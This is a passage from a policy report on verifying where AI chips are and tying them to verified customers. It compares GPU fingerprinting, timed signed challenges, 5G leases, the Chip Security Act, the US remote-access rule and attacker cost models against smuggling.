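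Tee and Happel look for a way to recognise a GPU without a secret key. Manufacturing leaves every chip slightly different, which affects the timing of its calculations. In Tee and Happel's test, many parts of a GPU try to update a shared counter at the same time. The order in which they succeed forms a pattern that is typical of that GPU and serves as its fingerprint.

If a GPU's fingerprint were fixed, an operator could record the first answer and replay it. Tee and Happel therefore start each race from a number, called the seed, that changes the fingerprint. Before selling a GPU, the maker would record its fingerprints for many secret seeds. A regulator could later send one of those seeds, compare the answer with the record, and time the reply to check the GPU's location.

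They tested this on 24 rented Nvidia H200s, running each of two seeds ten times on every GPU, for 480 runs in all. For each seed, they used eight of each GPU's runs as the record and kept two for testing. Matching each test run to the closest recorded fingerprint identified the right GPU 98.8 per cent of the time. Using the better match from a pair of runs raised this to 100 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 98.5 to 100 per cent.

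This is a promising result for a method that needs no new hardware, but the test covered only 24 GPUs. Tee and Happel say they would need to test many more GPUs and seeds to know whether the fingerprints are distinct enough. They also don't know how well a fingerprint survives years of use, shipping, restarts or temperature changes. The test was easier than a regulator's task would be, because the right answer was always among the 24 recorded GPUs. A regulator would also need to know how often the method would mistake an unregistered GPU or a simulation for the real one.

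Security is the hardest problem. An attacker must not be able to simulate the GPU or run the test faster than expected. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, so an attacker who made the calculation 1 per cent faster would save 29 milliseconds. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so in that time it could make the round trip to a GPU roughly 2,900 kilometres farther away. Signing with a stored key takes much less time, so an attacker could gain less by speeding it up.

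Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tried a different fingerprint, based on how long each part of a GPU takes to reach various areas of memory. One GPU's pattern hardly changed during six hours at full load. The method also distinguished two GPUs with 100 per cent accuracy, but they were different products with different numbers of processing units, so the result doesn't show that it can tell apart two GPUs of the same model. For that, they rely on earlier studies. They say the method isn't tamper-proof, since an owner can cut the power or refuse to run the test.

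To address the security problem, Tee and Happel propose developing many different fingerprinting tests. An attacker who had learned to fake all the known tests could still face a new one in the next challenge. But the maker has to run each test before selling the chip to have a trustworthy record for comparison. A test invented later would work only on new chips, unless an inspector visited the old ones and recorded their fingerprints on site.

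## Locating AI chips and tying them to verified customers

A signature identifies a GPU but doesn't show where it is. Satellite navigation is little help because its signals don't reach far into a data centre and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. The leading proposals instead measure how long a GPU takes to answer a signed challenge. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), found this method less precise than satellite navigation but harder to fake, and still precise enough to help enforce export controls.

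### From milliseconds to kilometres

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. The challenge has to reach the GPU and the answer has to come back, so each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most 100 km of distance. If the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the greatest possible distance is

*d* = ½ × 200 × *t* = 100*t* km.

Suppose a company has registered a GPU at a data centre near Kuala Lumpur, and the city has a landmark server, which is a trusted server at a known location. The server sends the GPU a random number and starts a clock. The GPU signs the number with its attestation key, and the reply arrives after 5 ms. If the signature is valid, the GPU is within 500 km of the server. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight, and network equipment and signing took up some of the 5 ms.

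The GPU can't be in Hainan, China's southernmost province, because the nearest part of Hainan is about 1,900 km from Kuala Lumpur. It could be in Singapore, which is about 300 km from Kuala Lumpur. One fast reply can therefore rule out China without showing which country the GPU is in. Replies to several landmark servers narrow the area, because the GPU must be within the distance that each reply time allows.

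The figure of 200 km per millisecond is for ordinary fibre. Microwave links carry signals at close to 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious regulator would assume that a chip with a 5 ms round-trip time could be up to 750 km away.

### Slack, relays and stolen keys

Now suppose that smugglers move the GPU to Shenzhen, about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, and leave a small computer in the Malaysian data centre to receive the challenges. The small computer can't sign the answers because it doesn't have the GPU's key, and it can't prepare them in advance because each challenge is a new random number. It has to forward the number to Shenzhen and wait for the signature, which takes at least 25 ms by fibre, plus any delay the relay itself adds.

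Whether the regulator catches this relay depends on the longest response time it accepts. Congestion can slow replies, so a strict limit will reject some compliant GPUs, but loosening it makes it easier for smugglers to hide a relay.

| Longest reply accepted | Greatest distance by fibre | Newly within reach of Kuala Lumpur |
|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 500 km | Singapore |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | Bangkok and, in theory, southern Hainan |
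| 30 ms | 3,000 km | Shenzhen and Hong Kong |

Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers could use private fibre and fast connections to make a GPU seem to be somewhere else. A private line can be much faster than the public internet without breaking the physical limit, so a regulator who based the threshold on ordinary internet traffic might accept a relay over a better cable.

A slow reply is weak evidence of where a chip is, because an operator can add delay by routing traffic indirectly, and networks can be slow even when nobody is cheating. A fast reply with a valid signature is much stronger evidence. A regulator who doesn't need an immediate answer can therefore send many challenges and use only the fastest reply. A GPU at its declared location needs to reply quickly only once to pass, since replies relayed from Shenzhen would always arrive too late.

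A stolen key defeats the check. If the small computer in Malaysia has a copy of the GPU's key, it can sign the challenge itself and reply within 5 ms while the GPU runs in Shenzhen. The measured time is correct, but it locates the small computer instead of the GPU. Smugglers would have to extract each key without ruining the GPU, which would be difficult. They could also try to take over a landmark server, which would let them falsify the measured times without touching a GPU.

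### What the tests have shown

Researchers have built a working prototype of a location check for Nvidia's H100. Avellar and Grunewald call it rudimentary, and Transformer reports that it ran on servers from Google's cloud, so a landmark network may not need its own buildings. The prototype is good evidence that existing keys can be used to answer timed challenges, but it doesn't show how well the check would work against smugglers with money and private cables.

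Alpay and Alpay measured how precisely network response times can locate rented GPUs. They first tested a machine in Sofia using 30 landmarks. The tightest limit on its distance from any landmark was 3,168 km, which ruled out New York and Mumbai but not Reykjavik. For a newer B200 GPU, they used RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices, and 169 devices responded. They discarded one that reported an impossibly short time, apparently because its registered location was wrong. The other 168 placed the machine within 44 km of its stated data centre. For an older V100, which was farther from its nearest landmark, the figure was 270 km.

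These tests show how much depends on having landmarks nearby. They show less about cheating, because the timed reply for the B200 came from the server's network port, not the GPU. Alpay and Alpay combine the times with a GPU fingerprint to guard against relays, but the fingerprint takes seconds to measure, so it doesn't prove that the GPU itself gave the fast reply.

In December 2025 Nvidia announced its own software, Fleet Intelligence, which helps customers monitor their GPUs across several data centres and can indicate which country the GPUs are in. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing a location check that times communication with its own servers, and the feature will reportedly appear first on Blackwell GPUs. Customers choose whether to install the software, and Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) object in *5G CATS* that an operator who installs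 it can also disable or remove it. A law-abiding cloud company could use such software to show that its GPUs are where they should be, but smugglers would not install it.

### The costs and CSET's assessment

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware would cost under $1 million and that the landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which corresponds to 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each. Both figures come from the 2024 IAPS report, so their repetition elsewhere isn't evidence that others have checked them. IAPS also estimated that a simple software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

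Even the highest figure is only 0.5% of the value of the $2.5 billion in servers in the New York case. But somebody also has to investigate the GPUs that fail, and Avellar and Grunewald describe BIS as short of money and dependent on outdated technology. They don't expect the $450 million the administration has requested for it for 2027 to close the gap.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the most cautious of the favourable assessments. It compares the available methods by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they are, and prefers a central system of timed challenges, with physical inspections to follow up leads. It judges this system more robust than video inspections, inventory software or having owners mail in their chips, and cheaper than relying on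 inspectors as the number of chips grows.

CSET expects such a system to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". It also warns that location checks have significant shortcomings that limit their net value and have received too little attention.

A GPU can't respond to a location check until somebody has installed it, powered it up and connected it to a network, and smugglers usually divert chips before then, in transit. They can also keep a GPU from ever contacting the landmark servers. The regulator would then know that the GPU was missing, but the GPU would still work in China, and the company that bought it might no longer exist.

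The check could still limit the damage if GPUs had to respond to it soon after delivery. In the New York case, the company in Southeast Asia allegedly kept buying servers for two years. If the GPUs in the first shipment had failed to respond within a few weeks, the manufacturer would have had a reason to withhold later ones.

CSET recommends letting companies choose their own method of verification at first. BIS could then make the best methods compulsory after a trial. CSET also wants a single organisation to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be and reporting when it isn't there, even after several resales. This could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party.

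Avellar and Grunewald propose that chip makers set up the landmark servers, whereas CSET recommends an independent operator certified by BIS, to avoid conflicts of interest. CSET's proposal is better, because a chip maker would be checking its own customers and might lose sales each time it reported one. The laboratories that tested payment terminals had a similar conflict, since they depended on fees from the manufacturers.

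### Checks over 5G

In a design published in November 2026, Rajaraman and colleagues try to reduce the slack by sending the regulator's challenges to the GPU over a private 5G cell instead of through the operator's server. A licensed carrier runs a cell at each approved data centre, and the GPU's package contains a 5G radio.

They estimate the slack with a simple formula. Let *T* be the longest reply the regulator accepts and *T*₀ the fastest reply an honest GPU has given. A smuggler can then hide a fibre relay of about

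*d* = ½ × 200 × (*T* − *T*₀) km.

In their simulations of ordinary 5G, the difference between *T* and *T*₀ was about 39 ms, enough to hide a relay of 3,900 km. A version of 5G for applications that need fast, reliable responses, such as remote surgery, cut the difference to 2.6 ms, enough to hide a relay of 260 km. With this version, the simulated regulator rejected every reply that came through a relay of 300 km.

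Rajaraman and colleagues set *T* so that one honest reply in a thousand fails, so a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, each checked once a day, would produce about 100 false failures daily. An earlier design for location checks over power lines erased a GPU's key after a failure, which would gradually disable honest customers' hardware. The 5G design instead gives the GPU a short lease each time it passes. If the lease runs out, the GPU stops computing until it passes another check. The regulator investigates only if a GPU fails nine of its last 1,000 checks. If failures are independent, an honest GPU should fail that often in about one in a million runs of 1,000 checks.

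Unlike the other proposals, this one makes a missing GPU stop working. But it requires a new GPU package, so it can't help with the GPUs that companies already own. The simulations had only one device on an otherwise idle cell, while a real cell might serve thousands of GPUs. They also did not test the proposed defence against fake base stations, which compares the GPU's report of its cell with the carrier's records. The regulator must also trust the carrier, which may be in the country where the regulator suspects smuggling.

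### Why labels and inspections need signatures

The alleged scheme in the Super Micro indictment worked because people inspected machines by eye. Besides the dummy servers and relocated serial-number labels, Avellar and Grunewald note that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. If the allegations are true, an inspector could have counted the servers, compared every label with the paperwork and found nothing wrong.

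Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the credentials of company representatives against names submitted in advance, looking for disturbed labels and testing whether the equipment works. They rate several ways of finding out where chips are:

| Method | Their rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Forged papers and hidden ownership |
| Live video | Medium | Staged or AI-generated pictures |
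| Visiting the data centre | High | High cost, and staged equipment |
| Demanding the return of a random chip | High | Replicas and swapped labels |
| Timing signed replies | High | No view of chips in transit, and possible relays |

For random returns, BIS would choose a serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby American embassy or similar office. The disruption should be small, since technicians already replace GPUs because of faults, at a rate of about 0.45 per cent a year in one group of 1,056. But the deadline is less convincing for a country near China, because a courier can fly a chip from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur in about four hours, whereas a check that requires a reply within 5 ms leaves no time to move it.

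Signatures would strengthen both visits and returns. An inspector could choose GPUs at random, have staff switch them on and send each one a challenge. This would expose dummies, as well as real GPUs with swapped labels, which would answer with the wrong key. Timed checks would cover the months between visits, when an operator might ship genuine GPUs away.

All these methods need a record of which chips should be where. Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS knows the quantities and customers on licence applications and export filings, but these records show past shipments rather than current stock. An inspector who finds 1,000 working GPUs can't tell that 500 are missing unless they know there should be 1,500.

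### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and a group of representatives from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would make the Commerce Department require a security mechanism on advanced chips that companies export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a revised version in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a critical blog post by a self-described non-expert, quotes the main provisions of that version:

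- Within a year of the bill becoming law, exported chips must have a mechanism that can reliably verify whether anyone has illegally diverted them, as far as this is practicable.
- Within the same year, Commerce must issue a rule on reporting. Companies would have to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still in permitted hands, or when there are signs of tampering, after a reasonable time for repairs.
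- Commerce must assess stronger mechanisms within two years, and may take up to two more years to require them.
- Commerce may keep a record of the location and end user of every exported chip, but doesn't have to.

The bill lets Commerce choose the mechanism, such as timed replies, on-site audits or companies' own declarations. It could become law without any GPU having to sign a challenge. According to *The Chip Security Act*, a page from CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, the bill also can't be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Leases like those in the 5G design would need separate legislation.

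Rehman objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections instead of random ones, because operators would have time to prepare. The earlier version also set a 180-day deadline for the first mechanisms, which is now a year. Rehman suspects that industry pressure lengthened it.

By early December 2026 the bill had not become law. Congress was considering it and two other chip-security bills for inclusion in the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes. Negotiators expected to publish the defence bill's final text that month.

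The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposes the bill. In July 2025 it joined other industry groups in asking for a technical review before any legislation, and warned that the requirements might cost too much without achieving their aims. In March 2026 it called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Opponents also fear that foreign customers will distrust chips that report to American servers and will buy from Chinese companies such as Huawei instead.

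Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, gave MIT Technology Review a different account of Nvidia's view in November. He said that Nvidia's representatives responded in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's summary of the interview, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

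Foster wants the bill to pass, and nobody else has confirmed the conversation. But his account is consistent with the H100 prototype and Nvidia's own software. Researchers have already run the check, so it is hard to call it "infeasible". It is fairer to call it "untested", because nobody has published a trial in which a determined opponent tried to fool the system. Nvidia could believe both that it can build the check and that smugglers would get around it.

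Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and the licence would have to be verified before the GPU could connect. Newsroom America does not describe how this would work. If the GPU itself enforced the licence, it would no longer be enough for smugglers to keep it away from the landmark servers.

### The remote-access rule

A GPU in Malaysia can pass every location check even while a barred customer, such as a company in Shanghai, rents it remotely.

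Under the American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, the licence requirement depends on whether a data centre serves companies from China or another covered country. The rule's threshold of 12,000,000 units of total processing performance is fairly low for AI work. An H100 scores about 15,800, so around 760 would reach the threshold.

BIS's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), covers indirect as well as direct access, so an operator can't avoid it by renting to an intermediary. Exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories must investigate their customers, including who owns or controls them. If a data centre later takes on a covered customer, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, needs the licence. BIS will consider applications case by case.

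Data centres that already served such customers when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue, or they "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster explains that the rule applies even when the controlled chips are only a small part of a foreign-made product. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and the law firm expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centres to be important issues.

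The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters, or an American parent, are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media or products in an online shop, are exempt from the remote-access requirement. This exemption depends on what the customer does with the GPUs, which attestation normally doesn't show.

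The licence requirement also depends on "knowledge" that the chips will serve a covered customer. BIS interprets knowledge broadly in its general guidance. An exporter that sees warning signs must ask questions, and it must not tell its sales staff to discourage customers from explaining their plans. But a customer with a convincing false story can still mislead a careful exporter.

### What a binding would require

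To check whether a data centre is following the rule, a regulator would need to know which customer is using which machines. Account binding for GPUs would require three things: a registry of chips, a record of which verified customer holds which machines and when, and a signed link between the two. In practice it might work like this:

1. When the maker sells a GPU, it enters the GPU's public key, serial number, performance and first owner in the registry.
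2. Each time somebody resells the GPU, the seller and buyer both sign a notice of the transfer, and the registry records the new owner and location.
3. Before renting out machines, the data centre verifies the customer and its ultimate parent. The customer registers a public key of its own.
4. The data centre writes a rental record, *r*, with the customer, the GPUs and the start and end times. Both sides sign it.
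5. The registry hashes *r* together with a fresh random number, *n*, and sends the result to each GPU as its challenge. The GPU signs it, and a landmark server times the reply.

Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs already sign a number that the verifier chooses, so the last step should not need new hardware. The signature would show that a particular GPU was responding near a known place after the data centre and the customer had committed to the record. If the record later proved false, neither could easily blame a clerical error or claim that the record concerned other machines.

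The registry could then add up the performance that each ultimate parent was using. Suppose one subsidiary of a Chinese company rents 400 H100s in one data centre and another rents 500 in a linked data centre. Neither rental reaches the threshold, but together they come to about 14.2 million units of performance. Without a common record, an operator that checked each subsidiary separately could miss this. The registry would also show BIS when a customer rents 700 H100s from each of several unconnected companies, even though that customer may stay below the threshold at each one.

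Some of the necessary parts exist, but nobody has joined them together:

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | A unique key in each recent Nvidia data-centre GPU | A registry that links keys to owners |
| Ownership | Export filings and licence applications | Current stock and later sales |
| Customer identity | Know-your-customer checks and billing accounts | A shared identifier for each customer and its parent |
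| Record of use | Data centres' own rental records | A common format and routine audits |
| Signed link | Intel's draft format for naming a machine's owner | A link to the tenant and the period of use |

BIS could build on its existing powers. It already requires foreign data centres with a special advance approval to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest extending these duties to others. CNAS (2025) proposed that BIS require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership, which would supply much of the registry's data. The Chip Security Act's optional record of locations and end users could serve as the registry.

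Auditors could also check the computing power a cloud company has provided against what it has declared for each customer. Avellar and Grunewald rate such audits as moderately effective. The audits would catch a company that left a large customer out of its records, if the auditors could see its bills and the systems that assign machines.

The GPU signs the rental record at the data centre's request, so its signature doesn't prove that the customer's programs are running on that GPU. To prove that, the request would have to come from software that the customer controls, inside a confidential virtual machine. The regulator would then be relying on the security of the server's processor, which the TEE.fail attack compromised.

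### How the link breaks

Resale breaks the link between a chip and its verified customer when the new owner doesn't tell the registry. Nvidia sells some chips directly, but many pass through server builders and a few large distributors, then through numerous small resellers around the world. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia and the server builders aren't liable for what a reseller does unless they know it intends to divert the chips. American law still applies to a foreign reseller, but BIS may need the local government's help to see the reseller's records.

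Requiring both parties to sign each transfer would help only if an unregistered sale had consequences. An honest buyer might refuse a GPU whose seller wasn't its registered owner, just as a careful buyer of a used phone checks for an activation lock. Smugglers' customers know what they are buying and wouldn't care. To give those sales consequences, timed location checks would have to reveal that the GPU had left, and the registered owner would have to explain why.

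Subletting is harder to detect because the GPU stays in place and keeps responding to checks. A verified company in Singapore could rent 2,000 GPUs and resell time on them to a company in Beijing. Every signature in the registry would be valid, but the registry would show only the Singapore company. A verified customer could also hand over its login details, much as owners of banned consoles bought the identities of other machines.

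The data centre might notice payments from an unexpected source, connections from China or far more computing than the tenant's business could need. But many honest companies rent GPUs to sell computing power to others. A regulator could require each of them to verify its own customers and add them to the record, which would then be only as reliable as the least careful company's checks. Hiding the final user wouldn't be technically difficult, though it would be illegal because the rule covers indirect access.

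Front companies break the link between a chip and its real user from the start by giving the registry a false customer. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes allegations that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. In October 2026, US authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a California server business, on an indictment alleging that false end-user papers were used to send more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore.

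Better research into ownership can expose some of these companies. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traced the owners behind a company that had imported $4.6 billion worth of chips and was already under American scrutiny. Comparing the chips a company has bought with those in its data centres can expose others. Epoch AI, a research group, cites Bloomberg reporting which suggested that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported from Nvidia. Reporters had to piece that comparison together from outside, but with a registry and timed challenges, BIS could compare a buyer's orders with the chips that respond every day. A gap would show only that chips were missing from the record, not who was using them.

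## Which lessons carry over to AI chips

The likely attacker of an AI chip owns the machine, as with games consoles, and somebody could come and inspect it, as with payment terminals. Each chip is worth far more than a console or a terminal. The table compares the precedents with AI chips, and its quantities and prices are rough orders of magnitude.

| | Android phones | iPhones | Consoles | Payment terminals | AI chips |
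|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely adversary | Owners who modify phones, and fraudsters | Fraudsters and thieves | Owners who want free games or want to cheat | Criminals and dishonest staff | Smugglers, operators and perhaps states |
| Number of devices | Billions | Over a billion | Tens of millions per model | Tens of millions or more | Millions |
| Price of one | $100 to over $1,000 | Several hundred dollars to over $1,000 | About $500 | A few hundred dollars | About $30,000 |
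| What one stolen key opens | At least 100,000 phones (old factory keys) or one phone (new keys) | One app on one phone | One console's online identity | One terminal's future payments, if terminals don't share keys | One chip's reports, but a server processor's key can vouch for any computer |
| Speed of revocation | Typically several days after Google finds a leak | At once, by the app's own server | At the next sign-in after detection | At once, by the merchant's bank | Possible online, but with no public record of speed |
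| Need for the network | For apps that check | For apps that check, and for set-up after erasure | For online play | For getting paid | None for computing |
| What the account link adds | Ties a phone to a bank customer | The same, and makes stolen phones harder to sell | Puts purchases and friends at risk | Sends the money to a known merchant | Could name the responsible customer, but no registry exists |

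The chip price comes from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which also cites an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023.

### When an attack pays

An attacker spends a fixed sum, *F*, on developing an attack. Each device then costs *c* to attack and brings a gain of *g*. If *g* is larger than *c*, the attack pays once the number of devices, *n*, exceeds

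*n* = *F* / (*g* − *c*).

The figures in the next table are illustrative. The gain from attacking a console is what its owner might save on games, allowing for the loss of online play. The gain from attacking a chip is how much more than the normal price a barred customer might pay. The attack costs the same in both cases.

| | $500 console | $30,000 chip |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per device (*g*) | $200 | $10,000 |
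| Cost per device (*c*) | $100 | $100 |
| Development cost (*F*) | $1 million | $1 million |
| Devices needed to break even | 10,000 | 102 |
| Profit from 10,000 devices | Nothing | $98 million |

The console hacker would also have to find 10,000 customers, each of whom might worry about a ban. A company with a cluster of 10,000 chips could pay for the whole attack itself and tell nobody.

Microsoft aimed to make modifying an Xbox One cost more than about $600. At that cost per device, the console attack in this example would never be profitable, but the number of chips needed for the cluster attack to break even would rise only from 102 to 107. To make the cluster attack unprofitable, a chip maker would have to raise the attacker's development cost above $99 million or the cost per chip above $9,900.

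Raising the cost per chip is usually more promising than raising the development cost, which an attacker can spread over more chips or avoid repeating by sharing the method with others. Rohlf (2024), a critical essay on chip governance, argues that an attacker should at least have to pay again for every chip. An attack that sometimes destroys the chip would have this effect. If extracting a key ruined one chip in four, the attacker would lose a $30,000 chip for every three successes, or $10,000 per success, which cancels the gain.

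However, the attacker may not need to break every chip. O'Gara and colleagues discuss rules that would limit how many chips can work together, and warn that a few altered chips could pass training results between groups meant to be separate. Suppose a rule divides the 10,000 chips into 100 groups, and one altered chip in each group is enough to connect them. Even at $9,900 per chip, altering those 100 chips would cost $990,000, compared with $99 million for all 10,000.

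The attacker also doesn't have to target the hardware. A shell company that costs $5,000 pays for itself with the first diverted chip, and spending more on tamper resistance doesn't prevent this. The calculation also doesn't apply to a government that wants the chips for its military and doesn't need to make a profit.

### Unique keys and shared flaws

The contrast between Android's shared factory keys and the Xbox 360's individual ones strongly supports giving every device its own key, as Nvidia already does with its recent data-centre chips.

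The Xbox 360 also shows that unique keys don't protect devices from a flaw they share. Its consoles had the same weakness in how they started up, so a cheap modchip could open one after another without anyone stealing a key first. Rohlf draws the same distinction for AI chips. One program may defeat all of them if they have the same memory error in their firmware, but an attack could cost much more if it requires custom equipment to extract a different secret from each chip.

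The verifier must also know which device should be attesting. In TEE.fail, attackers could use a key from one server processor to produce attestations for a different computer, because nothing tied the key to the machine doing the work.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying the design of chips so that one flaw affects only some of them. Somebody would then have to test every design. O'Gara and colleagues also point out that AI chips may last about three years, or be replaced by a new generation every two, which limits the time attackers have to find and use a flaw. The Xbox One's security held for well over three years, but TEE.fail defeated Intel's server processors in less than that.

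### Old devices as a way in

Exemptions for old or unsupported devices were a weakness in nearly every precedent. Jailbroken iPhones can falsely report that they don't support Apple's check. Criminals copied data from chip cards onto magnetic stripes because some cash machines still accepted stripes. Beeper's last method of registering phone numbers needed old iPhones with a permanent flaw. Baker and colleagues quote a 2024 assessment that publicly known jailbreaks worked only on iPhones whose owners had not updated them for several years.

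For AI chips, the exempt group would be large from the start. Nvidia's A100, which is older than the H100, doesn't support the attestation a regulator would want to use. O'Gara and colleagues warn that factories are producing ever more chips without governance features, so every delay adds to the stock. Replacing chips would be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

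Rohlf concludes that unless every sufficiently powerful GPU has the mechanism, "there is no protection at all", because an adversary will use the ones without it. Widevine is a good counterexample, since streaming services accept phones with weak protection but send them low-quality video. An exemption for old chips would be limited in a similar way, because they are slower. An H100 has slightly more than three times the performance of an A100 by the measure in the American export rules, so a smuggler would need over three times as many A100s to match a set of H100s, along with the space and electricity to run them. That would be harder, but a determined buyer could still do it.

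A regulator could reduce the danger by exempting individual chips instead of whole chip models. An old chip without a suitable key can't prove its age or identity, so someone would have to inspect it, record it and set a date for its retirement. If the exemption covered anything that reported itself as an A100, smugglers could program newer chips to do the same.

Chips that American rules don't cover are a larger gap. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on American hardware alone won't stop China from developing advanced AI.

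### Revocation and the cost of mistakes

Google has reason to hesitate before revoking an old factory key, because so many honest owners' phones share it. Individual keys and short-lived certificates largely solve that problem, and both could work for AI chips.

Revoking certificates doesn't solve a permanent flaw that every device shares. A chip maker could revoke 4 million certificates in an afternoon, but its customers would be left with up to $120 billion worth of chips that fail the check. The maker and the regulator would probably keep accepting those chips while they looked for another solution, much as banks kept using terminals that Cambridge researchers had compromised with a paper clip.

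CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes dealing with software flaws through a dedicated security module that would stop a chip from working until its owner installed the latest firmware. Owners of jailbroken PlayStations could refuse Sony's updates and keep playing offline, but this module would remove that choice. Rohlf expects updates to be harder than usual when an adversary holds the hardware. An attacker who had already taken over the module might be able to block the update meant to remove them.

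Shutting down AI chips by mistake would cost far more than wrongly banning a console. If computing time is worth an illustrative $2 per chip per hour, stopping a cluster of 10,000 chips costs $480,000 a day. A wrongly banned console costs its owner, at worst, about the price of another console. Ansari describes a proposal from RAND, an American research organisation, in which a chip without a valid licence falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance. For a company during a training run, this would be little better than switching the chip off. It would make more sense to investigate first, then withhold new shipments, and disable working chips only when the evidence is strong.

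### Accounts and traded identities

Payment companies give the best evidence that account records can reveal abuse that hardware misses. The Cambridge terminals leaked PINs without triggering an alarm, but banks could still trace fraud to a shop by comparing customers' records. Beeper's users were similarly detectable because thousands shared the same few Macs.

When a ban attaches to an identity, people will sell identities, as they did with the Xbox 360. This is a warning for bans on companies that use AI chips, because a new company is easier to obtain than a working console certificate.

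A chip seller could take a deposit, since it can't hold back its customer's earnings as a merchant's bank can. If the buyer stood to lose $10,000 for every missing chip, the smuggler's gain in the earlier example would disappear. An honest buyer of 10,000 chips would have to tie up $100 million, which at 5 per cent interest would cost $5 million a year, or 1.7 per cent of the price of the chips.

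Cloud companies are in a stronger position because they sell computing time continuously. Ansari notes that they already suspend customers and limit access to chips. In one proposal Ansari describes, a provider would add up each customer's use and issue a warning when the total reaches set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

Customers could avoid the warnings by splitting their work among providers. Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, a language model whose training took about 5.8 × 10²³ operations. In theory, its developers could have disguised the training as 58 jobs of 10²² operations each. Providers would have to share records to notice the pattern, and even shared records wouldn't help if the jobs appeared under 58 unconnected company names.

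### Bans on machines that work offline

An AI chip, like an offline console, can work without its maker's network. A ban can still be effective on a device that isn't always online if the owner needs something the maker can withhold. Activation Lock, for example, made iPhones less valuable to thieves by requiring a single check at set-up.

O'Gara and colleagues describe a licence that would create such a need even in an isolated data centre:

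1. The licence provider signs a file that allows one named chip to do a fixed amount of work.
2. The chip checks the signature with a public key in memory that nobody can change. It rejects files meant for other chips.
3. It also rejects any licence number it has already used, so that the owner can't load the same file twice.
4. A meter counts the work, for instance in clock cycles. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until it receives another licence.

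An employee could carry the next file into the building, so the chip would never have to connect to the internet. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) argues that the power to switch off a diverted batch of chips would discourage people from diverting them.

A licence check on AI chips would have to keep working through years in a smuggler's possession. An attacker could try to corrupt the meter or reset the memory that records used licences. Intel has sold processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence, but a customer who avoids that check gains much less than a smuggler with a forbidden cluster.

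The trade in phone parts suggests another weakness, which is that components can be removed and reused in other devices. In November 2023 the press reported on assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for AI data centres. O'Gara and colleagues propose pairing components so that they don't work in new combinations. Apple has paired iPhone parts in a similar way, which lowered the parts' value but didn't end the trade.

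### Certification and outside testers

The Cambridge study showed that an approved payment terminal could fail badly when people tried to break it. Baker and colleagues give a more recent example from computing. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's trusted platform module, which protects a computer's cryptographic keys, despite its high security certification.

Baker and colleagues found little sign that makers of fast chips invite this kind of testing. Academic specialists told them that hardware companies rarely ask leading research laboratories to attack their products. Intel reported that its own staff had found all 21 hardware flaws it counted in 2024. When Baker and colleagues wrote, Nvidia said it had no programme to pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Companies with such programmes rarely offered more than $100,000, while in the illustrative calculation, discovering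 such a flaw could be worth $98 million to a smuggler.

Microsoft's own engineers designed the Xbox One's defences, and the deepest of them lasted more than 12 years. This does little to weaken the case for independent tests, because the console's customers tested it too. Millions of people had one at home, including hobbyists who would have gladly published a break. Few hobbyists have a $30,000 chip and the server to run it, so AI chips will get much less of this unpaid scrutiny. A company that finds a flaw may also have good reason to keep it secret.

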